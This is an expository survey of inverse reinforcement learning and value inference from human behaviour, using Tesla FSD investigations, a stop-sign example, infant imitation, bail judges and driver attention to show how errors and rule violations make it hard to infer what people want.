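Outsiders rarely have the records they need for a diagnosis. Hill and Parkinson (2026) note in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in federal crash reports on Tesla limit what the public can learn from them. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla also asked for the European safety file to remain sealed. RDW says it can't always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

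NHTSA can demand more, and in its December 2025 letter it asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash in PE25012, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla has to state how the system classified each signal, sign and lane marking, whether the classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, what the car planned to do and what it showed the driver. With these records and a few others, an investigator could narrow down the cause.

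| What the records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The software missed the red light or classified it as green | Failure of perception |
| The camera read the sign correctly, but the software used a different limit from the map | Failure to combine the two sources |
| The software read the sign correctly, and a setting or written function allowed the act | Design |
| The software read the sign correctly, no function allowed the act, and drivers in similar training clips did the same | Copying |

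The last row requires the training clips, and none of the letter's eleven requests specifically covers the human driving on which Tesla trained FSD. NHTSA may not need those clips to decide whether the cars are defective, but without them the agency would struggle to establish that the cars had copied a violation from human drivers.

It can also be hard to tell whether a single network is copying drivers' violations or failing to perceive signs. If most drivers in the training data ignore a certain kind of sign, the network may never learn to recognise it, because doing so does little to improve its predictions. The log would then show a missed sign, although the drivers' behaviour was the original cause. In other cases, the display may show the correct sign while the part of the network that plans the path does not use it.

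Experiments on the software could help with both problems. An investigator could replay the scene with the sign removed, much as Smirnova and colleagues hid the meaning of signs from their planner. If the planned path stayed the same, the sign had no influence on it. Retraining the network without the clips in which drivers ignored such signs would then test whether it learned the violation by copying them. Tesla and Waymo could run these experiments, but a regulator would need their models, their training data and a great deal of computing power.

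## Inferring values when the kind of error is unknown

A developer who doesn't want a car to copy drivers' violations could try value inference instead: work out what drivers want, then build a car that pursues it. The hope is that slips and lapses will drop out, because nobody wants them. But the developer needs some assumption about how often people fail to do what they want. The usual choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that people choose better actions more often, with random deviations that become rarer as they grow more costly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, write it as

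P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here P(a | s) is the probability that a person takes action a in situation s. Q(s, a) is the total reward they can expect if they take that action and act as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The parameter β sets how random their choices are. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best action.

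### The stop sign under Boltzmann rationality

Each driver at the invented junction either stops or doesn't. Dividing the two probabilities and taking the logarithm gives

Q(not stopping) − Q(stopping) = (1 / β) × ln(660 / 340)

When β is 1, not stopping has an advantage of about 0.66. The table shows how this figure changes if the developer can sort the passes first.

| Passes the developer uses | Not stopping | Stopping | Advantage of not stopping |
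|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 660 | 340 | 0.66 |
| Without the 30 errors | 630 | 340 | 0.62 |
| Without the errors and the 10 justified deviations | 620 | 340 | 0.60 |
| Without the justified deviations, and with the errors counted as stops | 620 | 370 | 0.52 |

Even perfect sorting barely changes the estimate, because 620 drivers actually preferred to roll through. A car that maximised this reward would never stop, and neither would a cloned policy that always takes the most common action. The estimate describes what drivers prefer, and the formula has no term for what is permitted.

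If not stopping is better for drivers, the formula also implies that the 340 drivers who stopped were the ones deviating at random, as though obeying the law were the error. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. They assume that each person chooses the best option for reasons the observer sees only in part, so the choices only look random. On this reading, some of the 340 may have stopped because they saw a police car behind them, and the 10 had an officer in front of them. Both readings give the same probabilities, so a developer can't tell from how well the formula fits the data whether an unusual act was an error or had a good reason.

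Errors matter more where they are common. Suppose a hedge hides the sign, so 700 drivers miss it and 300 stop. The formula then gives not stopping an advantage of ln(700/300) ≈ 0.85, although all 1,000 wanted to stop. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), methods that look for the most likely reward function generally tend to give frequent actions a high reward, even when other actions are better.

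Errors also matter when someone uses the inferred preferences to predict the effect of a new policy, which is the main reason economists want them. Suppose a city introduces a penalty worth 5 on the same scale. With the unsorted figure, the advantage falls to 0.66 − 5 = −4.34, and the formula predicts that about 13 drivers in 1,000 will not stop. But a penalty doesn't affect a driver who never saw the sign, and the officer will still be waving people through. If only the other 960 respond, about 12 of them will roll, for a total of 12 + 30 + 10 = 52. The unsorted estimate is too low by a factor of four, even though sorting changed the advantage by only 0.06.

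The size of the advantage depends on the Boltzmann assumption as well as the data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning to act well and assumes only that their average shortfall shrinks towards zero. In general, their behaviour then reveals which action they prefer in each situation, but not by how much. The paper also notes that Boltzmann rationality is demanding, because it requires people to estimate the value of every action perfectly before choosing at random among them.

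### Splitting behaviour into wants and planning

Boltzmann rationality is one guess about how people turn wants into actions. A more ambitious learner would use behaviour to infer both people's wants and how they act on them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine both.

They call whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy a *planner*. It contains all of the person's rationality, biases and forgetfulness. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the resulting policy, then

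p(R) = π

A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for R, while an absent-minded one might return a policy in which the person forgets the shopping. The learner sees π and has to recover p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by assuming that the learner knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up, so more recordings would give it no new information.

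Any reward function R fits the observed policy π when paired with a planner p that ignores its input and always returns π, because then p(R) = π. For example, a driver who has always rolled through stop signs could still want above all to stop at every one, if the driver's planner produces the same behavior whatever the driver wants.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two older problems, both less serious than this one. The first is that all rewards could be multiplied by 100, or have the same amount added to each, which is harmless because it changes only the units. The second is that one setting may not reveal enough. A driver who rolls through a junction may want to save time or may dislike braking, and a developer could find out which by watching the same driver at a junction where a queue ahead means that stopping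 loses no time. Amin and Singh prove that, if the person always acts optimally, a learner who can choose the settings freely needs only a small number of them to remove this second ambiguity. Without an assumption of that kind, the planner that ignores its reward input fits the person's behaviour in every setting.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI does on the person's behalf, its shortfall will be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

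### Three explanations of a rolling driver

Many of the pairs that fit are absurd, and Armstrong and Mindermann single out three. They use a simple reward function, R_π, that gives 1 whenever the person does what π prescribes and 0 otherwise. For example, a driver might always roll through a certain stop sign when alone and always stop when the police are there.

| Planner and reward function | What this implies about the driver | What an AI that served this driver would do |
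|---|---|---|
| A planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything | The driver wants nothing and rolls anyway | Anything, since every result is equally good |
| A planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with R_π | The driver wants to do exactly what they do | Roll when alone and stop for the police |
| A planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with −R_π | The driver hates everything they do and always makes the worst choice | Stop when alone and roll past the police |

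All three explanations predict the driver's behaviour perfectly, but none of them can separate errors from violations. Suppose the driver misses the sign one day because a passenger is shouting. Under the first explanation, the driver had no wish that missing the sign could frustrate. Under the second, the driver wanted to miss it. Under the third, missing it was a failure, but so was every trip that got the driver to work.

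The second explanation is close to what the earlier calculation did. Rawat and Rust point out that a learner can always fit behaviour perfectly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability. At the invented junction, that gives ln 0.66 ≈ −0.42 for not stopping and ln 0.34 ≈ −1.08 for stopping, and the difference is again 0.66. The earlier calculation had only put the frequencies on a logarithmic scale. Treating the result as a fact about what drivers want also requires assuming that they choose according to the Boltzmann model and consider only what happens at the junction.

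### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has four steps:

1. Running a planner on its reward function produces π. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
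2. Each absurd pair consists of π and a few extra lines of code, such as a loop that finds the highest reward.
3. The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit, at least in any reasonable programming language.
4. A pair that people would find reasonable has to specify what the person wants and exactly how they go wrong, so it is longer.

The fourth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They support it with examples such as *anchoring*, where an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A reasonable pair would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to infer what people want from how they behave.

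This shows that a reasonable pair is long, but not that it is longer than the alternatives. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program for it might well simulate a person with wants and imperfect ways of pursuing them. The same argument would also apply to physics. A list of every position the planets have occupied is a kind of theory of their motion, and deriving the law of gravity from observations took a very long time, but neither fact shows that simplicity is a poor guide to physical laws.

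Another part of the argument doesn't depend on the fourth step. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function in any reasonable pair leaves the behaviour unchanged and lengthens the description by little more than two minus signs. For example, a driver who wants to get home quickly and safely, but underestimates the risk of rolling, becomes a driver who wants a slow and dangerous trip and keeps failing to get one. Even if simplicity led a learner to the right kind of explanation, it would provide very little reason to prefer the right sign.

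The obvious fixes also fail. Limiting the complexity of the reward function doesn't rule out the first absurd pair, in which the reward is always zero, and limiting the complexity of the planner doesn't rule out the other two. If the developer requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, a learner can use the first pair in some situations and the second in the rest. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the absurd pairs either.

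### Assumptions that could be enough

The theorem shows that to infer what people want, a learner needs assumptions about them that do not come from watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small number of them, together with plenty of data, will suffice. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. People must therefore already share some normative assumptions.

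Some assumptions would be very modest. Assuming that drivers rarely want to crash is enough to rule out the reading that the driver wanted a dangerous trip. If we assume that people tend to undo what they did not mean to do, hard braking just past the line is evidence of an error. Without that assumption, the driver may have wanted to cross the line at speed and then brake.

Evidence about how a person reached a decision can also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls a bet from Bob at poker. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he will win. She would call in either case, but anyone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she was relying on her cards or on Bob's manner. A record of where a driver looked can help in a similar way, but using it still requires assuming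 that people who look at a sign usually take it in.

Value inference can be useful without a general solution. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, which improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Travellers' choices of route probably match their preferences closely enough for the standard assumptions to work. Recommending a route also seldom requires judging whether travellers ought to want it.

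Kim and colleagues instead require someone to state how far, at most, each demonstrator's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward function consistent with all of these limits. Suppose one driver stops in 90% of passes, and a developer judges that this driver loses at most 0.05 per pass on average. If rolling were better than stopping by d, the driver would lose 0.9d per pass, so d can be at most about 0.056. If stopping were better by d, the driver would lose only 0.1d, so d could be as large as 0.5. This driver's limit therefore keeps any advantage for rolling small, no matter how many other drivers roll, as long as the developer sets loose limits for them.

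Kim and colleagues prove that, if the demonstrators vary enough, this method can recover the right set of reward functions even when no demonstrator is close to optimal. The method improves on trusting the majority, but its result depends mostly on the limits, which have to be correct. A developer who gave the tight limit to a driver who rolls 90% of the time would get the opposite answer.

Another response is to stop looking for a reward function. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people mostly continue patterns they have learned from their society, and that acting rationally is one such pattern. It appeals to Occam's razor, arguing that this account needs fewer basic assumptions than one in which everybody maximises a reward. The account might explain the 620 drivers' behaviour well, since rolling through may just be what people do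 at that junction. However, a developer who accepted it would still have to find out what the drivers or the people around them value.

### Which wrong assumptions do little damage

Any assumption simple enough to use will be partly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) observes that a complete account of how people's wants lead to their behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. A wrong assumption may also go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the learner still gets a well-defined reward function, though it may not be the person's own.

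In their work on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate asked which wrong assumptions still guarantee that the inferred reward function is close to the true one. They call two reward functions close if it would be safe to pursue one in place of the other. On their distance scale, 0 means the two functions rank all policies in the same order, and 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated.

A wrong value of β does no damage as long as it is positive. At the junction, setting β to 2 instead of 1 halves the advantage of rolling, to 0.33, but it also halves every other difference in value, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A negative β would describe a person who prefers worse actions, much like the driver in the third absurd explanation.

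A wrong assumption about how people weigh the future is much more dangerous. Suppose a driver gives each second 0.90 times the weight of the second before, and the learner assumes 0.91. Adding a bonus of 1,000 for crossing the line without stopping and a penalty of 1,098.90 one second later to the learner's reward function wouldn't change how well it fits the recordings, because the two items cancel by the learner's weights (0.91 × 1,098.90 ≈ 1,000). By the driver's weights, they leave a bonus of 1,000 − 0.90 × 1,098.90 ≈ 11 for rolling, which far outweighs the 0.66. Reversing the signs of both items would produce an equally large bonus for stopping. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the difference between the two weights, the learner can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

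The same is true of a wrong assumption about what actions lead to. Suppose the time saved by rolling is worth 1 to a driver. An advantage of 0.66 then implies an expected loss of 0.34 from a crash. If the driver believes that one pass in a million ends in a crash, they must count a crash as a loss of 340,000. But if the true figure is one in 100,000 and the learner assumes the driver knows it, the learner will infer a loss of 34,000, a tenth of the driver's own figure. James Reason found that habitual violators tend to underestimate the chance of harm, so this mistake is especially likely with them.

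A small change in behaviour can matter, even though it did not at the invented junction. If 505 drivers failed to stop and 495 stopped, not stopping would have an advantage of ln(505/495) ≈ 0.02. Removing 30 drivers who failed to stop by mistake would change that to ln(475/495) ≈ −0.04 and reverse the conclusion. Skalse and Abate prove that, under Boltzmann rationality and a wide class of similar assumptions, very different reward functions can produce nearly identical behaviour.

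These results are about guarantees, so they describe the worst case. Few developers would accept a reward function that gives a bonus of 1,000 and an equal penalty a second later. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the learner to a smaller set of reward functions may avoid some of these problems, though the set must include the true one.

### Meaning to stop, but not when late

In the example with weights of 0.90 and 0.91, both the driver and the learner discounted the future *exponentially*, so the weight fell by the same proportion with each step. Behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to *hyperbolic*, in which a reward t steps away has the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. This weight drops sharply at first and more slowly later, so people can change their minds just because the time to choose has come.

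Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym example in which k = 1. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. Before joining, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

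The same figures apply to a driver who believes in stopping at stop signs but doesn't do it when late. On a late day, stopping brings an immediate loss of 16 and a gain of 30 one step later, in safety and a clear conscience. One step before the line, stopping is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = +2, so the driver intends to stop. At the line it is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the driver rolls through. On an ordinary day the loss is only 10, so stopping is worth −10 + 30/2 = +5 at the line, and the driver stops.

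By the definitions used so far, the late roll is a deliberate violation, because the driver sees the sign and chooses to break the rule. But it also goes against the driver's own judgement, which philosophers call weakness of will. A learner that assumes exponential discounting would miss this conflict. Consider a second driver with the same costs and benefits who halves the weight of an outcome for each step of delay. At the line, stopping is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 on late days and +5 on ordinary days, as for the first driver. But in advance, stopping on a late day is worth −16/2 + 30/4 = −0.5, so this driver never meant to stop on late days. The two drivers would look the same in recordings of the junction, although only the first endorses the rule on late days.

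What people do beforehand can sometimes separate them. Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways of dealing with changing preferences:

| Kind of person | At the gym | On a day when they may be late |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute: keeps to the original plan | Joins and exercises | Stops at the sign anyway |
| Naive: does not expect to change their mind | Joins, then goes home | Intends to stop, then rolls through |
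| Sophisticated: expects to change their mind | Does not join | Leaves home earlier |

Someone who leaves early to avoid rolling through the stop sign shows that they would rather stop. The naive driver takes no such precaution, so a developer might have to ask what the driver intended, and could not easily check the answer.

Knowing exactly how a person discounts the future would not solve the problem, even with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly any setting where choices affect what happens next, other reward functions will fit the person's behaviour equally well but recommend a different policy to someone who discounts exponentially. The only exception is an exponential discounter who gives the next step exactly the same weight as the person does. A developer who wanted the car to drive as the late driver would without the impatience therefore couldn't reliably infer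 that behaviour from the driving.

People may also look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modelled this in 52 people who steered a pedestrian through simulated traffic and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated motorway. Their method predicted people's next action correctly 64.7% of the time in the first task and 71.8% in the second, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method. Measures of how far ahead people planned also correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that the measures capture something real. But the inferred reward function was consistent with the one from the standard method, so the gain came mainly from a better account of planning and is not evidence that either method had found what the people wanted.

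Even a perfect account of the late driver's planning would not settle which of the driver's preferences a car should follow. The driver plans to stop at the line but, on reaching it, wants to roll through. If the car treats the choice at the line as the driver's real preference, it will help them break a rule they believe in. If it follows the earlier intention, it will overrule the driver's current wishes, and they may have a good reason to hurry that morning.

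## Inference that models how people go wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out inferring what people want from their behaviour alone, but a learner can do better if it also has an account of how people go wrong. Take the junction where a hedge hides the stop sign and 700 drivers in 1,000 don't stop. Boltzmann rationality implies that these drivers prefer not stopping. Suppose instead that a share m of drivers miss the sign, and that a share p of those who see it drive on anyway. Then

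m + (1 − m)p = 0.7

If eye-tracking shows that 70% of drivers miss the sign, p is 0, so everyone who sees the sign stops. If only half miss it, p is 0.4. The recordings fit both values equally well, so the estimate of p depends on where m, the share of drivers who miss the sign, comes from and whether it is right.

### Goals, plans and actions

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a more detailed account, in which people can go wrong at three points.

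| What goes wrong | How the model produces it | Closest kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | At each step, the person may swap the goal for a similar one, or switch back | Lapse or mistake |
| The plan | The person thinks only a few steps ahead, acts, then plans again | Mistake |
| The action | The person occasionally does something other than what they planned | Slip |

The model fits Reason's categories only loosely. Someone spelling "pear" with lettered blocks may build "paer" because they briefly lost track of the order, which is like a lapse, or because they believe that is the spelling, which is a mistake. The model treats the two alike. It also has no memory that could fail. The researchers attribute locking yourself out of the house to poor planning, although many people do it because they forgot their keys.

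The planning itself is noisy. When the simulated person considers which position to explore next, the model picks position s with a probability proportional to

exp(−f(s) / γ)

where f(s) is the cost of reaching s plus an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, and γ sets how haphazard the search is. In a maze, the estimate ignores locked doors, so the simulated person tends to head straight for the goal and discover too late that a key is missing.

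The researchers inferred goals from actions using a method from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020). A program starts with several hundred hypotheses, each combining a possible goal with a partial plan for reaching it. After every action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the action and replaces unlikely ones with copies of likelier ones. It extends a plan only when the person has reached the end of it, which often saves a lot of computation. Some earlier methods assumed that people can always achieve their goals, so those methods could not identify someone's goal after an irreversible failure.

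### A locked gem and a misspelled pear

Alanqary and colleagues tested whether the model's inferences match those of human observers. In the first experiment, 20 people watched 16 animations of a figure in a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opened only one door. In some animations the figure took a perfect route, and in others it took a few false steps, went back for a key, or used up its keys so that it could never reach its gem. The animations paused at certain points so that participants could choose the gem they thought the figure wanted, and they earned more money for accurate guesses. After two participants were excluded, the average answers correlated with the model's at .87.

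In one animation, the figure wants a red gem behind two doors. It uses its key on the first door without collecting the two other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second. Participants recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, and the model inferred the same. The Boltzmann model's estimate instead shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the figure could still reach without a key. The Boltzmann model assumes people know the value of every position, so someone who wanted the red gem would hardly ever make it unreachable, and failing to get something therefore counts as evidence of not wanting it.

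The second experiment used lettered blocks. Thirty-two people each watched 10 animations of someone stacking blocks to spell one of five words, and the researchers excluded five participants. The correlation was .86. When the stack read "paer", participants thought the word was "pear", while the Boltzmann model favoured "reap" because it takes fewer moves to reach.

The simpler models were sometimes just as good. The Boltzmann model did slightly better on false steps in the maze and did well on short-sighted plans with the blocks. The researchers suspect that those plans looked like random noise because undoing them took only one or two moves. They also chose each model's settings to best match participants' answers, which inflates all the correlations. However, their full model beat the others across most of the settings they tried.

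Participants could often infer the goal without identifying the error. When asked whether a mistake had occurred, 81% noticed one in the maze and 70% with the blocks, but participants accurately identified the mistaken actions only 20% of the time. A developer who paid people to label the slips in driving videos might get poor labels even from people who understood where the driver was trying to go.

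Both experiments used tiny worlds and a short list of possible goals that the observer already knew. The researchers also designed the animations to make one kind of error more likely than the others. Turning back one step from the front door is probably a slip and turning back at the bus stop is probably bad planning, but many real cases lie in between.

There were also no rules to break. A locked door physically stops anyone without a key, but a driver can roll through a stop sign. In this model, that driver would look like someone who only wanted to get across or whose foot had slipped. To recognise a deliberate violation, the model would need some representation of the rule.

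### What infants copy

Infants already treat accidents differently from intended acts. In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998), 20 infants watched an adult do two things to an object, after which something interesting happened. The adult said "There!" after intended actions and "Woops!" after accidental ones. The infants copied almost twice as many of the intended actions as the accidental ones. Because they could hear the adult's voice, the experiment doesn't show that they could have recognised an accident from the movement alone.

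The lamp experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király is closer to the problem of justified deviations. According to *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, 69% of infants copied an adult in touching the lamp with their forehead when the adult's hands were free, but only 21% did when the adult was holding a blanket with both hands.

*Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* reproduced this difference but then tested whether the blanket had simply distracted the infants.

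| What the infants saw | Copied the forehead touch |
|---|---|
| The adult's hands were free | 10 of 14 |
| The adult's hands were holding the blanket | 4 of 14 |
| The same, but the adult had already worn the blanket during five minutes of play | 11 of 15 |
| The adult's hands were free, with red smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 |

If the infants had been reasoning about why the adult didn't use her hands, getting used to the blanket should not have made them copy more. The result with the smiley faces is less informative because it did not differ significantly from either of the first two.

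Another explanation is that infants find it easier to copy someone in a posture they would use themselves. Infants put their hands on the table to lean forward, but an adult holding a blanket doesn't. Paulus and colleagues found support for this, but Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that the results have other explanations. Posture also can't explain why 11 of 15 infants copied an adult whose hands were under the blanket.

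More recently, two studies with 63 children found no significant difference between when the adult's hands were visible and when they were covered. The adults did not pretend to be cold, so the children may have had less reason to think the blanket mattered. In an earlier study, one-year-olds copied selectively only when the adult's hands were tied to the table. Infants may therefore need a very obvious constraint, if they reason about constraints at all. The evidence that they discount marked accidents is much stronger.

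### When a judge's decision counts as an error

In New York City, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. If a judge detains someone whom a statistical model rates as low-risk, the judge may have misjudged the risk, may care more than others do about missed court dates, or may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the data.

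Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when a researcher can call such decisions errors. A judge makes *systematic prediction mistakes* if no preferences of an allowed kind, combined with accurate beliefs and any private information, could have produced the judge's decisions. Rambachan proves that nobody can detect such mistakes without further assumptions. One reason is that if every characteristic of a defendant can affect what the judge wants, some set of preferences will fit almost any pattern of decisions. The other is that nobody observes whether detained defendants would have appeared in court, so the judge could always have known that they would not.

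An *exclusion restriction* solves the first problem. It assumes that some of the defendant's characteristics affect only the judge's beliefs about risk, not the judge's preferences. For example, a researcher might allow judges to be harsher on defendants of a certain race or age, but assume that a record of missed court dates matters to judges only because it predicts more missed dates.

For the second, Rambachan uses the fact that courts assign judges to cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants in a certain group, and 9 of those fail to appear. If all 100 had been released, at most 19 would have failed to appear: those 9 plus the 10 who were detained. A stricter judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants, and 5 of those fail to appear. At most 14 of the 30 this judge detained, or 47%, would therefore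 have failed to appear.

Now suppose that the strict judge also releases some defendants from a riskier group of the same race and age, and that 50% of them fail to appear. The judge could have had fewer missed court dates, without detaining more people, by releasing some of the first group and detaining some of the second. Courtroom impressions can't explain the decisions either, because the 50% and the 47% already describe the people the judge chose to release and detain. In general, the decisions are consistent with accurate beliefs only if

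max μ₁(x) ≤ min μ̄₀(x)

where μ₁(x) is the share of released defendants in group x who fail to appear, and μ̄₀(x) is the largest possible share of detained defendants in group x who would have. The comparison covers only defendants who are alike in every characteristic that may affect the judge's preferences.

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, at least 5,000 each. The table shows the share who failed, after a correction for testing many judges at once.

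| What may affect the judge's preferences | Judges who failed the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

At least a fifth of these judges therefore made systematic errors. The true share may be higher, because the test doesn't detect every error. Where the data were informative, the judges' beliefs responded too little to the difference between defendants with the lowest and highest predicted risk.

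Classifying these as errors still depends on the exclusion restriction. A judge may think that people with clean records deserve leniency, whatever their risk. If so, the defendant's record affects the judge's preferences, and the test could count a moral view as an error.

The test also doesn't detect violations. When it allows race to affect preferences, a judge can pass while deliberately detaining Black defendants at a lower risk than white ones. The same problem would arise with drivers. Suppose visibility along the crossing road affects the chance of a crash, but not how much a driver dislikes crashes or delays. A driver who rolls through blind junctions but stops at equally busy open ones has probably misjudged the risk. A driver who rolls through only where the view is clear may have judged the risk correctly, but is still breaking the law.

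Knowing where people make errors can help a developer decide what to automate. Rambachan compared the judges who failed the test with an algorithm, using a worst-case measure that combined missed court dates and detentions. Replacing these judges' decisions only for defendants at the extremes of predicted risk, where the errors were, never made the outcome worse and improved it by up to 20%. Replacing all their decisions made it up to 25% worse under some weightings of the two, perhaps because the judges had useful private information about the other defendants. But decisions to override an algorithm are often not well informed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

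### Drivers who ignore ice

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, tried to infer what drivers pay attention to from how they drive. They assume that a driver plans with a simplified picture of the road that leaves some objects out. Including an object costs mental effort but may lead to a better plan, and the driver may also have a habit of noticing or ignoring that kind of object. For a single patch of ice, the probability that the driver takes it into account is

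1 / (1 + exp(−(B − 1 + λ)))

where B is how much noticing the ice improves the expected result, 1 is the cost of attention, and λ is the habit. A driver from southern California might have a negative λ for ice. If B is 8 and λ is −10, the driver notices the ice only about 5% of the time.

The researchers first tested this on a grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to infer the habits from the routes. This worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. Under the formula, if hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100, a driver will almost certainly notice it whether λ is −10 or +10. The habit therefore has little effect on the route, which makes it hard to infer.

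They also gave a standard inverse reinforcement learning method the routes of a driver who tended to ignore ice. The method could explain the routes only by adding a reward for driving on ice, and even then it predicted them poorly. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

In a more realistic test with ten traffic scenes from Waymo's data, the method recovered the attention habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. But no human drove in any of these tests, and the method was given what the drivers wanted. With real drivers, it would have to infer both what they want and what they tend to notice, which brings back much of the original problem. The method also assumes that a driver's picture of the road stays fixed throughout a scene, so it couldn't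 represent a driver who notices a stop sign late and then brakes.

### Asking people and letting them correct the machine

A developer can also ask for more evidence. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances, either because the distance doesn't matter or because they were concentrating on the cup. Their model gives each feature of the task its own level of attention:

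P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here τ is the path, φᵢ measures feature i, such as closeness to the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they gave it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the path, so someone who cares a lot but gives little attention (θ = 5, β = 0.1) looks the same as someone who cares a little and gives full attention (θ = 0.5, β = 1).

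The method looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them, and uses a language model to pick out those likely to matter. The person then receives a message that names the unclear feature, for example the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations with that feature in mind. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such a message than after no guidance or only watching the robot.

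This should help with inattention, but it could easily miss violations. Drivers who roll through a stop sign at the same speed every day show little variation, so the method would treat their speed as carefully controlled and prompt no questions. If asked, the late driver who believes in stopping might demonstrate a full stop, but that could reflect either the rule the driver endorses or only what the driver thinks the developer wants to see.

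People can also correct a machine while it is working. *MILE* (2025) models when they do so by assuming that they take over if the action they would choose is much better than the one they expect from the robot. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) notes that most earlier work learned only from the correction itself and ignored when or why the person made it. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, found that what people did after taking over was particularly useful for inferring their goal, and that what the robot had done beforehand was useful for predicting when they would correct it.

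However, corrections contain errors too. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's immediate action was about as good when people intervened as when they didn't. What set the interventions apart was that the robot had stopped making progress. The researchers therefore model a person as more likely to intervene when

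V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ

where V measures how promising a situation is, k is the number of steps the person looks back, and δ is the least progress they will tolerate. This model ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with real people did. The corrections were also often worse than the best available action, and sometimes followed a different strategy from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side. The researchers' own method therefore treats a correction as a hint about what to try, and succeeded 10% to 50% more often than competing methods.

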